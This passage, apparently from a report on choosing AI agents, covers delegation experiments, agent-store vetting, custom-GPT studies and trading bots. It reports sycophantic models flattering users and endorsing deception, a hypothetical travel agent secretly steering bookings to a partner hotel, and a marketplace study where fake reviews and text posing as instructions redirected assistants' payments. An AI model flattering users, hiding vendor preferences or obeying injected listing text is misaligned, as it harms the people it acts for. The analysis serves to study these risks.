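The people who programmed agents contributed something in more of the rounds, and those whose group had failed gave considerably more when a surprise second game let them reprogram, so they weren't more selfish. They had trouble hitting the target precisely. If three agents give 2 in every round and the fourth gives 2 in nine rounds and 1 in the other, the group ends up with 79, one unit short of the target. A person watching the pot would add the missing unit in the last round, but an agent can do so only if its owner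 planned for this case. In the version with five possible contributions, about half of the groups with agents fell short.

These are configuration errors, because each agent followed its owner's rules but the rules didn't quite do what the owner wanted. The follow-up doesn't contradict the 2022 study as directly as the success rates suggest, because its groups were smaller, its risk was lower and its agents had different rules, as Terrucha and colleagues themselves point out. Neither study found that ready-made agents beat self-programmed ones in a fair comparison. But the follow-up does weaken the idea that people can escape hidden mismatches by building their own agent, since their own configuration errors may also create mismatches.

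There is also a theoretical case for ready-made agents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) summarises a model of the same game by several of these researchers. In the model, people who play directly can make mistakes in any round, whereas people who delegate can make them only when selecting or programming their agent. Delegation increases group success across a wide range of error rates, and populations tend to shift towards ready-made agents rather than ones they must program. However, the model assumes that a ready-made agent behaves as described, so it does not cover agents with hidden preferences.

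To find out whether people notice such a preference, researchers could repeat the 2022 experiment but describe the agent that gives nothing as one that gives 2, then count how many participants object after watching it play. None of these studies did anything like this. The closest evidence is the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which fewer than one person in ten detected the promotion when the model had instructions to hide it. That experiment did concern goals, but its participants were assigned a model and chose a book, so we can't tell from it how they would have chosen between a loyal model and a disloyal one.

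### Preferring the agent that agrees

People sometimes do notice how an assistant behaves, and like it for the wrong reason. Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving somebody.

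Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. People rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 people. In that version, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

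Unlike the experiments with good and bad systems, this one concerns goals. A sycophantic model may be able to give frank advice but gives approval instead. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on what the person wants. It suits someone who only wants comfort, but someone who wants to save a friendship gets a worse adviser and rates it more highly. She can see the flattery but probably doesn't recognize the harm it does.

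The participants were asking about personal conflicts, where there is no price or date to check the answer against, so the effect may be weaker for a travel agent, but it needn't disappear. Suppose the traveller mentions that she likes the look of the €135 hotel. One agent calls it an excellent choice and books it. Another points out that a comparable room costs €120 and asks whether she still wants the €135 one. The second agent serves her better, but it has also questioned her taste and made her answer another question. If she reacts like the participants in these experiments, she may well prefer the first agent.

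This makes the hidden-quality problem worse than in Akerlof's market, where buyers don't prefer the bad cars. Cheng and colleagues warn that users' preferences give developers a reason to train models to be sycophantic. A vendor could do this without intending to by keeping whichever version of its agent users rate more highly, as with the sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment. A chooser who relies on other users' satisfaction, or on her own after the first week, may then be choosing an agent for how readily it agrees with people.

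## How agent stores list, rank and vet what they offer

A traveller who chooses an agent based on other users' satisfaction usually relies on a store's star ratings or rankings. The store has already decided who may publish, what to test and which agents to show first. These decisions can keep out fraudulent or broken agents, but they do much less to stop an agent that books the right dates at a hotel run by its developer's business partner.

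### What a vendor has to show

Both individuals and companies can submit plugins to OpenAI's directory. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a vendor must first verify its identity, and OpenAI rejects anything published under an unverified name. The vendor then uploads its package, chooses a category and writes a subtitle of at most 30 characters and a longer description. OpenAI scans the skills and the tool definitions on the vendor's server before its review team considers the plugin. OpenAI says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it doesn't promise that a person will try every plugin.

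The vendor also writes the test cases. For a plugin with a server, OpenAI asks the vendor to submit five requests the plugin should handle, each with the expected result, and three it should refuse or handle in some other safe way. The vendor also supplies a video and a test account with sample data. Plugins that contain only skills need no test cases or video.

The travel agent's vendor might submit the request "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for four nights under €600" and give a list of available hotels with prices as the expected result. The agent would pass with its partner's €540 hotel at the top, because it is available and within the budget. A reviewer would need to know about the comparable room at €480 and expect to see it first to catch the 15% rule, and the vendor has no reason to write a test that checks for this.

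OpenAI's written rules are stricter than this test. Its *Plugin guidelines* require plugins to address the user's request directly and forbid them to serve advertisements or conceal their behaviour. A secret preference for one hotel group arguably breaks these rules. But the guidelines don't mention commissions, and a vendor could argue that the partner's hotel is a relevant result rather than an advertisement. The reviewer would also have to discover the preference first.

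Salesforce's AgentExchange, a store for businesses, is harder to enter. A vendor must belong to Salesforce's partner programme, have a distribution agreement and supply a test environment with its product installed, according to Salesforce's *Submit Your Solution for AgentExchange Security Review*. Techzine reports that every submission undergoes extensive vetting and a full security review. Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* describes that review as a "black-box, time-limited process" and warns vendors that it sometimes misses types of problem at first. The review looks for security weaknesses, such as a way for an outsider to read customers' records, so it may not catch an agent that securely sends every order to its vendor's favourite supplier.

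Microsoft comes closest to testing for loyalty. It tells vendors who submit agents to its marketplace that it verifies their email address, employment and business. For its Security Store, which offers agents for computer security work, Microsoft also requires that an agent install and run as described, and that it contain no instructions that "deviate from user intent or the stated purpose of the agent". If the 15% rule were in the system prompt, it would clearly violate this requirement, and a reviewer who read the prompt could catch it. The requirement is less useful if the vendor ranks the hotels on its own server, because the agent's instructions then need not contain the rule.

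Some firms run their own agent store. Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026) explains how an employee can submit a Microsoft Copilot agent to the company's catalogue, where an administrator approves or rejects it. The administrator works for the chooser, which is an advantage over a public store. But Microsoft doesn't notify administrators of new submissions, so the firm needs another way to alert them.

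### What can change after approval

OpenAI's automated checks on a published plugin's server cover its tools' definitions. If the vendor changes only the results a tool returns, OpenAI requires no new scan or submission, and users get the new results as soon as the vendor deploys them.

The travel vendor could therefore pass review in March with an honest ranking, sign a contract with a hotel group in April and put the group's hotels first the same day. But changing a skill's text requires a new review, so a vendor that wanted to hide a preference would do better to put it on the server.

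A store could hardly avoid this gap completely, because hotel prices change all day and nobody could review every new set of results. OpenAI can remove any plugin without notice, and it investigates plugins that users report as harmful or misleading, but users must first notice something to report.

### Which agents appear first

Publication alone brings a plugin very little attention. OpenAI says people can find a new plugin through a direct link or by searching for its name. The plugin appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it for "enhanced distribution", which may also include suggesting it to users who weren't looking for it. OpenAI bases the selection on real-world utility and user satisfaction, and developers can't request it. Few plugins are selected at publication, according to OpenAI, so even a new vendor with an agent that serves its users' goals usually has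 to find its first users elsewhere.

AgentExchange customers can search by what they want to do. Digital Today reports that a search for "contract optimization", for example, brings up electronic signature products. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, says the store tailors recommendations to each firm's Salesforce and Slack setup. This probably helps firms find agents that work with their systems, but a compatible agent can still favour someone else's interests over the firm's.

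Outsiders can find it hard to tell what makes an agent popular in a store. How the GPT Store determines a GPT's popularity was a research question in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025). The table shows what the usual signals measure and how the partner rule would affect them.

| Signal | What it measures | Effect of the partner rule |
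|---|---|---|
| Installs | How many people have chosen the agent | Rises if commissions let the vendor offer it free |
| Star rating | How satisfied the people who left a rating were | Falls slightly if a few users notice |
| Engagement | How often or how long people use it | Little change, or a rise if the agent prolongs the search |

An agent's install count depends partly on how prominently the store has displayed it. If a store features one of two equally good agents, and the featured agent gains 1,000 users a week while the other gains 50, they will have gained 10,000 and 500 users after ten weeks. If the store then ranks agents by installs, it will be treating its own decision to feature one as evidence of that agent's quality.

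Ratings contain some information about loyalty, but it gets lost in the average. Suppose one user in twenty notices the travel agent's steering and gives it one star, while the rest give it 4.7 on average. Its overall rating is then about 4.5, the same as a loyal agent could get if it crashed for one user in twenty. The traveller could learn more by checking the one-star reviews for complaints that the agent passed over cheaper rooms. AgentExchange has over 186,000 reviews of apps, agents and integrations, according to Techzine, and some may come from firms that audit their suppliers. A buyer could learn more about loyalty from one of those firms' reviews than from a hundred by people who liked their hotel.

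Ranking by engagement can favor less useful agents, since an agent that books a trip quickly generates less engagement than one that draws out the search. Trading-bot platforms also rank by past returns, which have different problems.

A store could measure loyalty more directly if it could see which rooms were available at the time of each booking. It could then check a few hundred bookings per agent and publish how often the agent had passed over a cheaper comparable room. This would be expensive and would work only where somebody can define "comparable", but it would capture what the other signals don't measure.

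### When the store takes a share

How a store ranks agents can affect its own income. According to Salesforce's *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?*, the company takes 15% of each sale, plus $0.30 per transaction for the payment processor if the customer pays by card. A vendor that sells ten licences at $50 a month each pays Salesforce $75 of its $500 monthly revenue.

Suppose 100 firms search a store for an agent that handles invoices. If the store lists agent A first, 30 of them buy it at $20 a month. If it lists agent B first, 15 of them buy it at $50 a month. With a 15% cut, the store earns $90 a month from A or $112.50 from B. A ranking that maximised the store's income would therefore put B first, although twice as many firms would have bought A. The store would be ranking agents the way the travel agent ranks hotels, but at the earlier stage when firms choose an agent.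 It could also arrive at this ranking unintentionally, by testing both and keeping the one that brought in more money.

None of this shows that Salesforce ranks agents by what it earns from them. Salesforce also sells the platform the agents run on, so it could lose far more than one commission if a customer regrets a purchase and leaves.

The fee can harm loyal vendors even if the ranking is fair. In the earlier example, a loyal agent was worth 100 to the buyer and cost 70 to supply, while a disloyal one was worth 40 and cost 20. With a 15% fee, a vendor has to charge its cost divided by 0.85 to break even.

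| | Loyal | Disloyal | Disloyal, with 15 from third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price without a fee | 70 | 20 | 5 |
| Lowest price with a 15% fee | 82.35 | 23.53 | 5.88 |
| Buyer's gain without a fee | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Buyer's gain with the fee | 17.65 | 16.47 | 34.12 |

Even for a buyer who can see everything, the loyal agent's advantage over the ordinary disloyal one falls from 10 to about 1. The agent with third-party income loses little, because the store takes its share only from the buyer's payment, not from the hotel group's. But a store that relies on these fees earns almost nothing from cheap sponsored agents, which gives it a reason to rank them lower. Which effect matters more probably depends on how many buyers take the first agent on the list.

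OpenAI's rules create a similar pressure. They currently forbid plugins from selling subscriptions, credits or other digital products, though people can sign in to an account they already pay for. A developer who wanted to fund a loyal travel agent with a small monthly fee would have to find subscribers outside ChatGPT, while an agent funded by hotel commissions needs no payment from its users.

### What studies of custom GPTs found

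The GPT Store is closing, but researchers had several years to study what its review process let through. When the store opened, OpenAI required builders to verify their name or website and introduced a new system of human and automated review. The studies from 2025 and 2026 describe GPTs that were publicly available under that system.

Users of many GPTs could find out little about where their data went. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined medical GPTs, including 170 that could send data to outside services through a feature called Actions. Only 73 of these (43%) had accessible privacy policies, and seven linked to an unrelated policy. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), which covered GPTs in general, found working policies for 92 of the 109 outside domains it identified. The difference may arise partly because the second study counted domains rather than GPTs, so a service used by many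 GPTs counted only once.

A working link to a privacy policy doesn't guarantee that the policy is accurate. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* notes that OpenAI required GPTs with outside services to provide a link but did not review what the policy said. One GPT still had a placeholder address, and five linked only to the service's homepage. For plugins, OpenAI now tells vendors which subjects a policy must cover, and says plugins are commonly rejected for returning user data that their policies don't disclose. The written rules are clearly better. Even so, the traveller would learn from a complete privacy policy who receives her data, but perhaps nothing about who pays the vendor.

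The same medical study found that the GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules came largely from a few authors. This is a good reason to check publishers as well as products, because banning one such author removes many bad listings at once. A ban works only if the author can't come back under another name. The study also shows that a listing may not reveal a violation. In 16 cases where assessments conflicted, the GPT had no suggested opening questions, and neither its name nor its description indicated a violation.

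Popular agents also attract copies. OpenAI bans copycat plugins, but a reviewer who sees only names and descriptions may not be able to tell which of two similar agents copied the other. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) therefore investigated copying by examining GPTs' instructions as well as their behaviour. Its sample of 10,000 came from three groups with different numbers of conversations, so that it included less popular GPTs. A copy can keep everything a chooser liked about the original and add a partner rule, which reviews of the original wouldn't reveal.

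Outsiders could read many GPTs' instructions. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) describes earlier work that tracked the 10,000 most popular GPT apps for five months and reported that nearly 90% of their system prompts remained exposed. It also describes GPTracker, a tool Shen and colleagues used to search the store for misuse by builders. This exposure is bad for honest builders who want to protect their work, but it also means that a researcher could have searched thousands of prompts for rules that favour a partner. OpenAI could do so much more easily because it stores the instructions.

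These studies looked for broken rules, poor privacy practices and weak security. They didn't test whether a GPT that followed the rules recommended the best option for its user, so we can't use them to estimate how common hidden mismatches are.

In February 2026, VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious add-ons in an open agent marketplace. Bouzoukas later suggested that such marketplaces publish what share of their extensions have a verified publisher and clear access disclosures, and how quickly they can disable one found to be harmful. People could use these figures to compare stores, which is easier than comparing thousands of agents.

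### When another agent does the choosing

Increasingly, software processes a listing before a person reads it. ChatGPT selects which installed plugin to use for a request, and Salesforce's tool for building agents suggests other agents and tools during the building process, as Digital Today reports. Microsoft told vendors in a 2024 version of its *Validation guidelines for Copilot agents* that a good description also helps Copilot discover an agent. Vendors therefore have a reason to write descriptions that make a model more likely to choose their agents. OpenAI forbids descriptions that try to make the model favor one plugin over others, and tells vendors not to give tools names such as "pick_me" or "best".

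*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models choose in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents acted for customers, and service agents acted for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. The customers and businesses were all invented, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

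Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing if it missed any. If a meal costs $20 on average, for example, the right meal is worth $40. A customer who wants outdoor seating and pays $18 for the meal gains $22 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and loses $18 if it doesn't.

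GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as assistants, came very close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched the request. They did worse when they had to write their own searches and work through a realistic list. Their choices depended heavily on the shortlist, so an agent store, which makes the shortlist, can have a large influence on what gets chosen.

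Customers' total gain fell when the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to minimal, so it might do better with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that extra conversations filled the models' context with poor matches and made early offers more likely to be bad.

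Bansal and colleagues gave the assistants three identical businesses and changed only their order in the list. The order made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B favored the last position, choosing it 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, compared with 33% expected by chance.

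The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer, taking it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor (60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third).

Taking the first offer saves time without harming the customer if all the offers are equally good. The customer loses out when the offers differ and the assistant stops before it has seen the better ones. The losses with longer lists suggest that this happens, but that experiment also changed how many businesses the assistant had to consider, so it doesn't isolate the effect.

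The wording of a description swayed some models much more than others. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add invented awards, fabricated reviews or frightening claims about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little in most conditions. The smaller models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. When GPT-4o or one of these smaller models did the choosing, text disguised as instructions to the assistant often redirected all payments to the business that added it. How well a person is protected from a dishonest listing may depend on which model her assistant runs, and the vendor may have picked a cheap one.

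These models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do. Bansal and colleagues also instructed every assistant to get the best deal for its customer, and they attribute the losses to mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. But such mistakes could still favour disloyal agents. An assistant choosing between two travel agents may receive the first offer from a disloyal one that searched only three booking sites, while the loyal one is still searching its twenty-fifth. If the assistant accepts that offer, it will never see the cheaper room the loyal agent would have found. Instructing the assistant to wait for several offers and set them out in a table might help, as a neutral comparison table did when models were recommending sponsored flights.

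## Trading bots: choosing by past performance

Someone who uses a trading bot can see her balance every day, while a traveller never sees the room her booking agent passed over. Trading platforms can also rank bots by how much money they made, whereas most agent stores have only stars and install counts. These figures make trading bots easier to compare, but a past return depends on luck, the market and how much risk the bot took, as well as on skill. A customer who picks the top-ranked bot may therefore be selecting mostly for luck and risk.

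### How people rent, buy and copy bots

A customer can rent a bot for a monthly fee, buy a strategy in a store, or copy a trader. When she copies a trader, the platform repeats that trader's orders in her account. *When Influence Misleads* (2025) describes copying at eToro, one of the largest such platforms. Users could copy a single trade or have eToro automatically copy all of a trader's future trades. With automatic copying, the copied account works like a pre-built agent, whether a person, a fixed rule, or a language model makes the decisions.

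Copied trades are proportional, as Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) explain in *Copy Trading*. If the trader puts 1% of a portfolio into a share, the platform puts 1% of the copier's money into it. The copier can stop copying at any time, and the platform then closes her copied positions at the current price.

Several parties can earn money from these arrangements:

| Payment | Who typically receives it | What increases it |
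|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The bot's vendor | Customers who stay longer |
| Referral fee | Whoever sent the customer to the broker | New accounts, or more trading in them |
| Spread or commission | The broker or exchange | More and larger trades |
| Share of copied money | The copied trader | More copiers with larger accounts |
| Share of profits | The strategy's author | Larger gains |

Only the last payment depends directly on whether the customer makes money, and its recipient doesn't share her losses.

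In 2018, according to Apesteguia and colleagues, ZuluTrade paid copied traders half a pip on the volume their copiers traded. A pip is 0.0001 in most exchange rates, so half a pip on a €10,000 euro-dollar trade is $0.50. If 100 copiers each copied ten such trades a day, the trader would earn $500 a day, whether the copiers won or lost. eToro offered its popular traders fixed payments and up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them.

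A high rank is therefore valuable. On the four platforms that Apesteguia and colleagues examined, fewer than 9% of ranked traders had any copiers. Among those who did, the top 5% had 61% to 93% of all copiers.

### Records that somebody invented

If a customer's €10,000 falls to €6,000, she can't tell from the balance alone whether the vendor invented the track record that attracted her, the bot has no skill, or its author took a large gamble with her money.

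Invented performance records are the simplest case. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, warned about them in its January 2024 advisory, *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. Fraudsters had promised returns of tens of thousands of per cent, or bots that win every trade. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, published its own warning about AI investment fraud the same day, according to Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024).

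The CFTC's main example is Mirror Trading International. Over about three years, its operator, Cornelius Steynberg, took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. He guaranteed that a proprietary bot would earn at least 10% a month trading currencies, which compounds to 214% a year. But he traded very little of the money. He used demo accounts to show fake balances, paid earlier investors with some of the new investors' money, and kept the rest. The advisory also cites CFTC press releases from 2019 to 2023 about other cases.

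The CFTC advises people to research the company's background, check how old its website is, run a reverse image search on photos of its staff and get a second opinion. These checks can expose a fake company, but a real company with a useless bot could pass them all. A customer whose bot trades through her own account at a reputable broker can also verify that the trades took place.

### How luck produces a winner

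The Sharpe ratio is the usual measure of return per unit of risk. It is a bot's average return above that of cash, divided by its volatility (the standard deviation of its returns). Both figures are annual, so a bot that beats cash by 10 percentage points with a volatility of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

If 100 bots have no skill, each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. If a bot's yearly volatility is *σ*, its average return over *T* years has a standard error of *σ*/√*T*. Dividing by *σ* gives the standard error of its Sharpe ratio, 1/√*T*, which is 1 for a single year. Each bot's measured Sharpe ratio after one year is therefore roughly a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

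The chance that one draw stays below *x* is Φ(*x*), the normal distribution function. If the bots are independent, the chance that all 100 stay below *x* is

Φ(*x*)<sup>100</sup>

This equals one half when Φ(*x*) is about 0.9931, which gives an *x* of about 2.46. The average for the best bot is slightly higher, about 2.5. At 20% volatility, the best bot would therefore beat cash by about 50% in a year, on average, through luck alone.

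The same calculation gives the average Sharpe ratio of the best bot in other rankings of bots without skill:

| Number of bots | Three months of results | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Rankings are least reliable when they compare many bots over a short period, and platforms often rank traders by the previous month or year. Many bots hold the same coins or shares, so 100 of them may behave more like 30 independent ones. This overlap leaves fewer chances for a bot to rank first by luck, but it also means a rising market can make nearly all of them look good at once.

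The winner may still be better than average if some bots do have skill. Suppose true Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate of a bot's true ratio is then a fifth of its observed ratio over one year, because 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) is 0.2. The top bot of 100 would show a ratio of about 2.8 on average, and a customer should expect about 0.56 from it in future. That is better than the zero she should expect from a random bot, but far below last year's result.

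A vendor can create the same problem before it publishes anything. It can run many versions of a strategy in a backtest (a simulation on past prices) and offer only the best. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of versions can produce high simulated performance. Analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so an investor can't tell how much to discount the result.

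*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a study from Quantopian, a platform where users wrote trading algorithms, compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025). The gap between backtested and later performance was larger when users had done more backtesting, as one would expect if they were fitting their algorithms to past data.

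Noise in the later results partly explains this low R². Over six months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 1, this noise would limit even a perfect measure of skill to an R² of about 0.33. The backtests' R² was still far below that limit.

Professional products have the same weakness. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 commercially promoted strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live trading. With that drop, a strategy with a ratio of 1.5 in the backtest would have about 0.4 in live trading.

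Copying a trader with real skill may not reproduce her results. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) shows that on markets where every purchase raises the price, a copier pays more than the original trader even when buying immediately after her. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) measured this price difference on prediction markets in October 2026. Followers paid on average 0.6 cents more for a share that pays one dollar if the bet succeeds. Simulated copying gained about $44, while live copying lost about $3. On the 18 trades that closed in both, each version lost about $3.20, so the simulation's profit came from trades that the live account did not match. A record of simulated copying can therefore mislead even if its prices are accurate.

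### Language models with money to trade

Backtests have another weakness when a language model makes the decisions, because the model may remember what happened. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero.

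Live tests avoid this problem, but they are short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models on US shares and prediction markets for 50 days, and the live competition in *When Agents Trade* (2025) had run for two months at publication. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena that opened on 19 November 2025 and gave each agent $10,000 in simulated money. Models that could explain finance well often failed to trade profitably.

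The system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) traded a simulated $100,000 for 102 trading days. Even over that period, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.6 due to luck. The language models cost about $4.40 per trading day, or roughly $1,100 a year, which is about 1% of a $100,000 account but 11% of a $10,000 one.

The largest of these tests, reported in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), covered 3,505 accounts that customers had funded with real cryptocurrency. The same language model traded small crypto tokens for every account for 21 days from 26 February 2026. The median account finished with 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Customers still withdrew 92% of the total they had deposited, probably because the larger accounts lost less.

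Fees may explain some of the losses. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an account that traded its whole balance 30 times would lose half its money even if prices never moved.

Barton and colleagues, who run the platform, also followed a second group of agents, which customers created themselves and which traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. In the last week of the study, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of human accounts of a similar size on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders do. An agent's rank in one period hardly predicted its rank in the next (correlation 0.018). Identical agents that started 15 minutes apart could also get quite different results. In one pair, one agent gained $21 and the other lost $88.

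Some reports are more favourable. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated account that returned 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 14.4%. The account also had a larger temporary loss than the fund. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return does not show that the system's language models can pick shares.

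Wang tried to separate skill from market movements by running six models 91 times through three periods, including a rising market, a falling one and a crash. In the median run, exposure to the market and common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that these exposures don't explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

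Wang also reports that the 95% interval for a single run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, almost exactly the width implied by a one-year record's standard error of 1. These backtests used small and mid-sized models, and a larger model might do better, but someone choosing between two bots would struggle to see the difference in a year of returns.

### Risk the customer did not ask for

The models in Wang's tests picked shares no better than chance, but they followed rules reliably. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced an agent's shareholdings by 30.3 percentage points in all six comparisons. A vendor can therefore set a bot's level of risk with an instruction that the customer never reads.

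A bot author who takes a share of profits has a reason to choose more risk than the customer wants. Suppose the customer invests €10,000 and the author keeps 20% of any gain. The author can offer a cautious strategy that is certain to earn 5% or a risky one that is equally likely to gain or lose 40%.

| | Cautious | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit before the fee | €500 | €0 |
| Author's average fee | €100 | €400 |
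| Customer's average result | €400 gain | €400 loss |

The risky strategy pays the author four times as much, although it makes nothing on average. The author receives €800 of a €4,000 gain and the customer €3,200, but the customer bears all of a €4,000 loss. If the listing shows only a winning year, this mismatch is hidden from the customer.

More generally, if a strategy's return is normally distributed with an average of zero and volatility *σ*, the author's expected fee is about 0.4 × 20% × *σ* of the customer's money, so tripling the volatility triples the expected fee.

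Some contracts pay the author only for gains above the account's previous peak, a rule known as a high-water mark. The rule stops the author from charging twice for the same gain. But after a 40% loss, the strategy would have to gain 67% before the author earned another fee, so the author may prefer to abandon it and publish a new one.

It works better if the author invests in the same strategy. An author who invested €6,000 would expect to make €400 from the cautious strategy (€300 in returns plus the €100 fee), the same as from the risky one. An author who cares only about average income would therefore choose the cautious strategy if they invested more than €6,000 for every €10,000 from customers. But if customers had put in €1 million, the author would need to invest more than €600,000.

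Rankings can also reward hidden risk. Some platforms rank traders by the percentage of their trades that made a profit. A bot that gains €1 on each of 99 trades has a perfect record. If it then loses €150 on the hundredth, it still has a 99% success rate, but it has lost €51 overall.

Customers may also choose excessive risk when they see who did best. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 176 people at the University of Heidelberg. Participants chose one of four assets, ranging from a safe one to one that would crash about four times in five if held to the end. They then chose again. One group of 80 people repeated the task, while two groups of 48 first saw a list of the 80 people's earlier choices and profits, ranked by profit. One of these two groups could also copy a person on the list without knowing what that person would choose next.

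In the group that could copy others, 17 people did, and 12 of them copied the top earner. All but two copied someone who had previously chosen the riskiest asset. If copiers are assumed to have intended the earlier choice of the person they copied, 65% of this group chose the riskiest asset, compared with about 32% of those who only repeated the task and 48% of those who saw the list but couldn't copy. Participants' earlier choices between lotteries suggested that only one of the 48 should have wanted that much risk. More cautious people were, if anything, more likely to copy.

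The copiers were lucky, because the top earner switched to a more moderate asset and did well with it. Apesteguia and colleagues rightly judge the choices by the risk people took rather than by the results. But the experiment used students and small sums, and some of the increase in risk had nothing to do with copying, since the share who chose the riskiest asset also rose from 15% to about 32% among those who saw no list. Participants could see which asset each person had chosen, whereas a listing on a real platform may reveal much less about how somebody earned a high return.

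Trading accounts on real exchanges often collapse. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, followed 10,395 accounts on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange with public trading records, for 11 months from June 2025. About a quarter of them (2,621) fell more than 70% from their peak, mainly through trading losses, and didn't recover soon afterwards. The count excludes collapses on days when the whole market crashed. Peng selected accounts that had once held at least $25,000, not accounts known to be copied, so the figure may not apply to popular traders.

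A copier can't rely on a change in the trader's behaviour to warn her. In 69% of the collapses that Peng could analyse, the trader showed no gradual change, such as increased borrowing. A change came before the losses in only 9%.

The setup can matter more than later behaviour. In the second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, trend-following agents on the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up the collateral. Trend-following agents on lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. The customer chose the setting, so this is partly a configuration error, but a customer would have little reason to expect a trading-frequency slider to change the risk of liquidation so much.

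Some platforms let a copier set a limit at which copying stops, such as a loss of 20% of her money. Peng finds that such a simple limit reacts to sudden collapses at least as early as monitoring the trader's behaviour does. The copier doesn't need to know whether the trader was unlucky, unskilled or paid to gamble. She may still lose more than 20% if the price jumps past her limit before the platform can sell.

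## Testing an agent before adopting it: design and sample size

A trading bot's past return is hard to interpret, partly because the customer had no say in the conditions under which the bot earned it. In a trial, the chooser sets the conditions. The traveller makes only one or two trips a year, so she can do little more than check a few bookings by hand, but even a fairly small firm can learn a lot. Suppose a consultancy whose staff make 300 trips a year is considering an agent like hers. (Its figures are invented.)

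### Setting up the trial

The consultancy should decide what counts as success before it sees any results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the former International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also starts with this step. A booking might count as a success if the dates and place are right and no comparable room was more than 3% cheaper. The firm also has to define "comparable" in advance, because a manager who has already seen a pleasant hotel will easily find reasons why a cheaper one isn't comparable.

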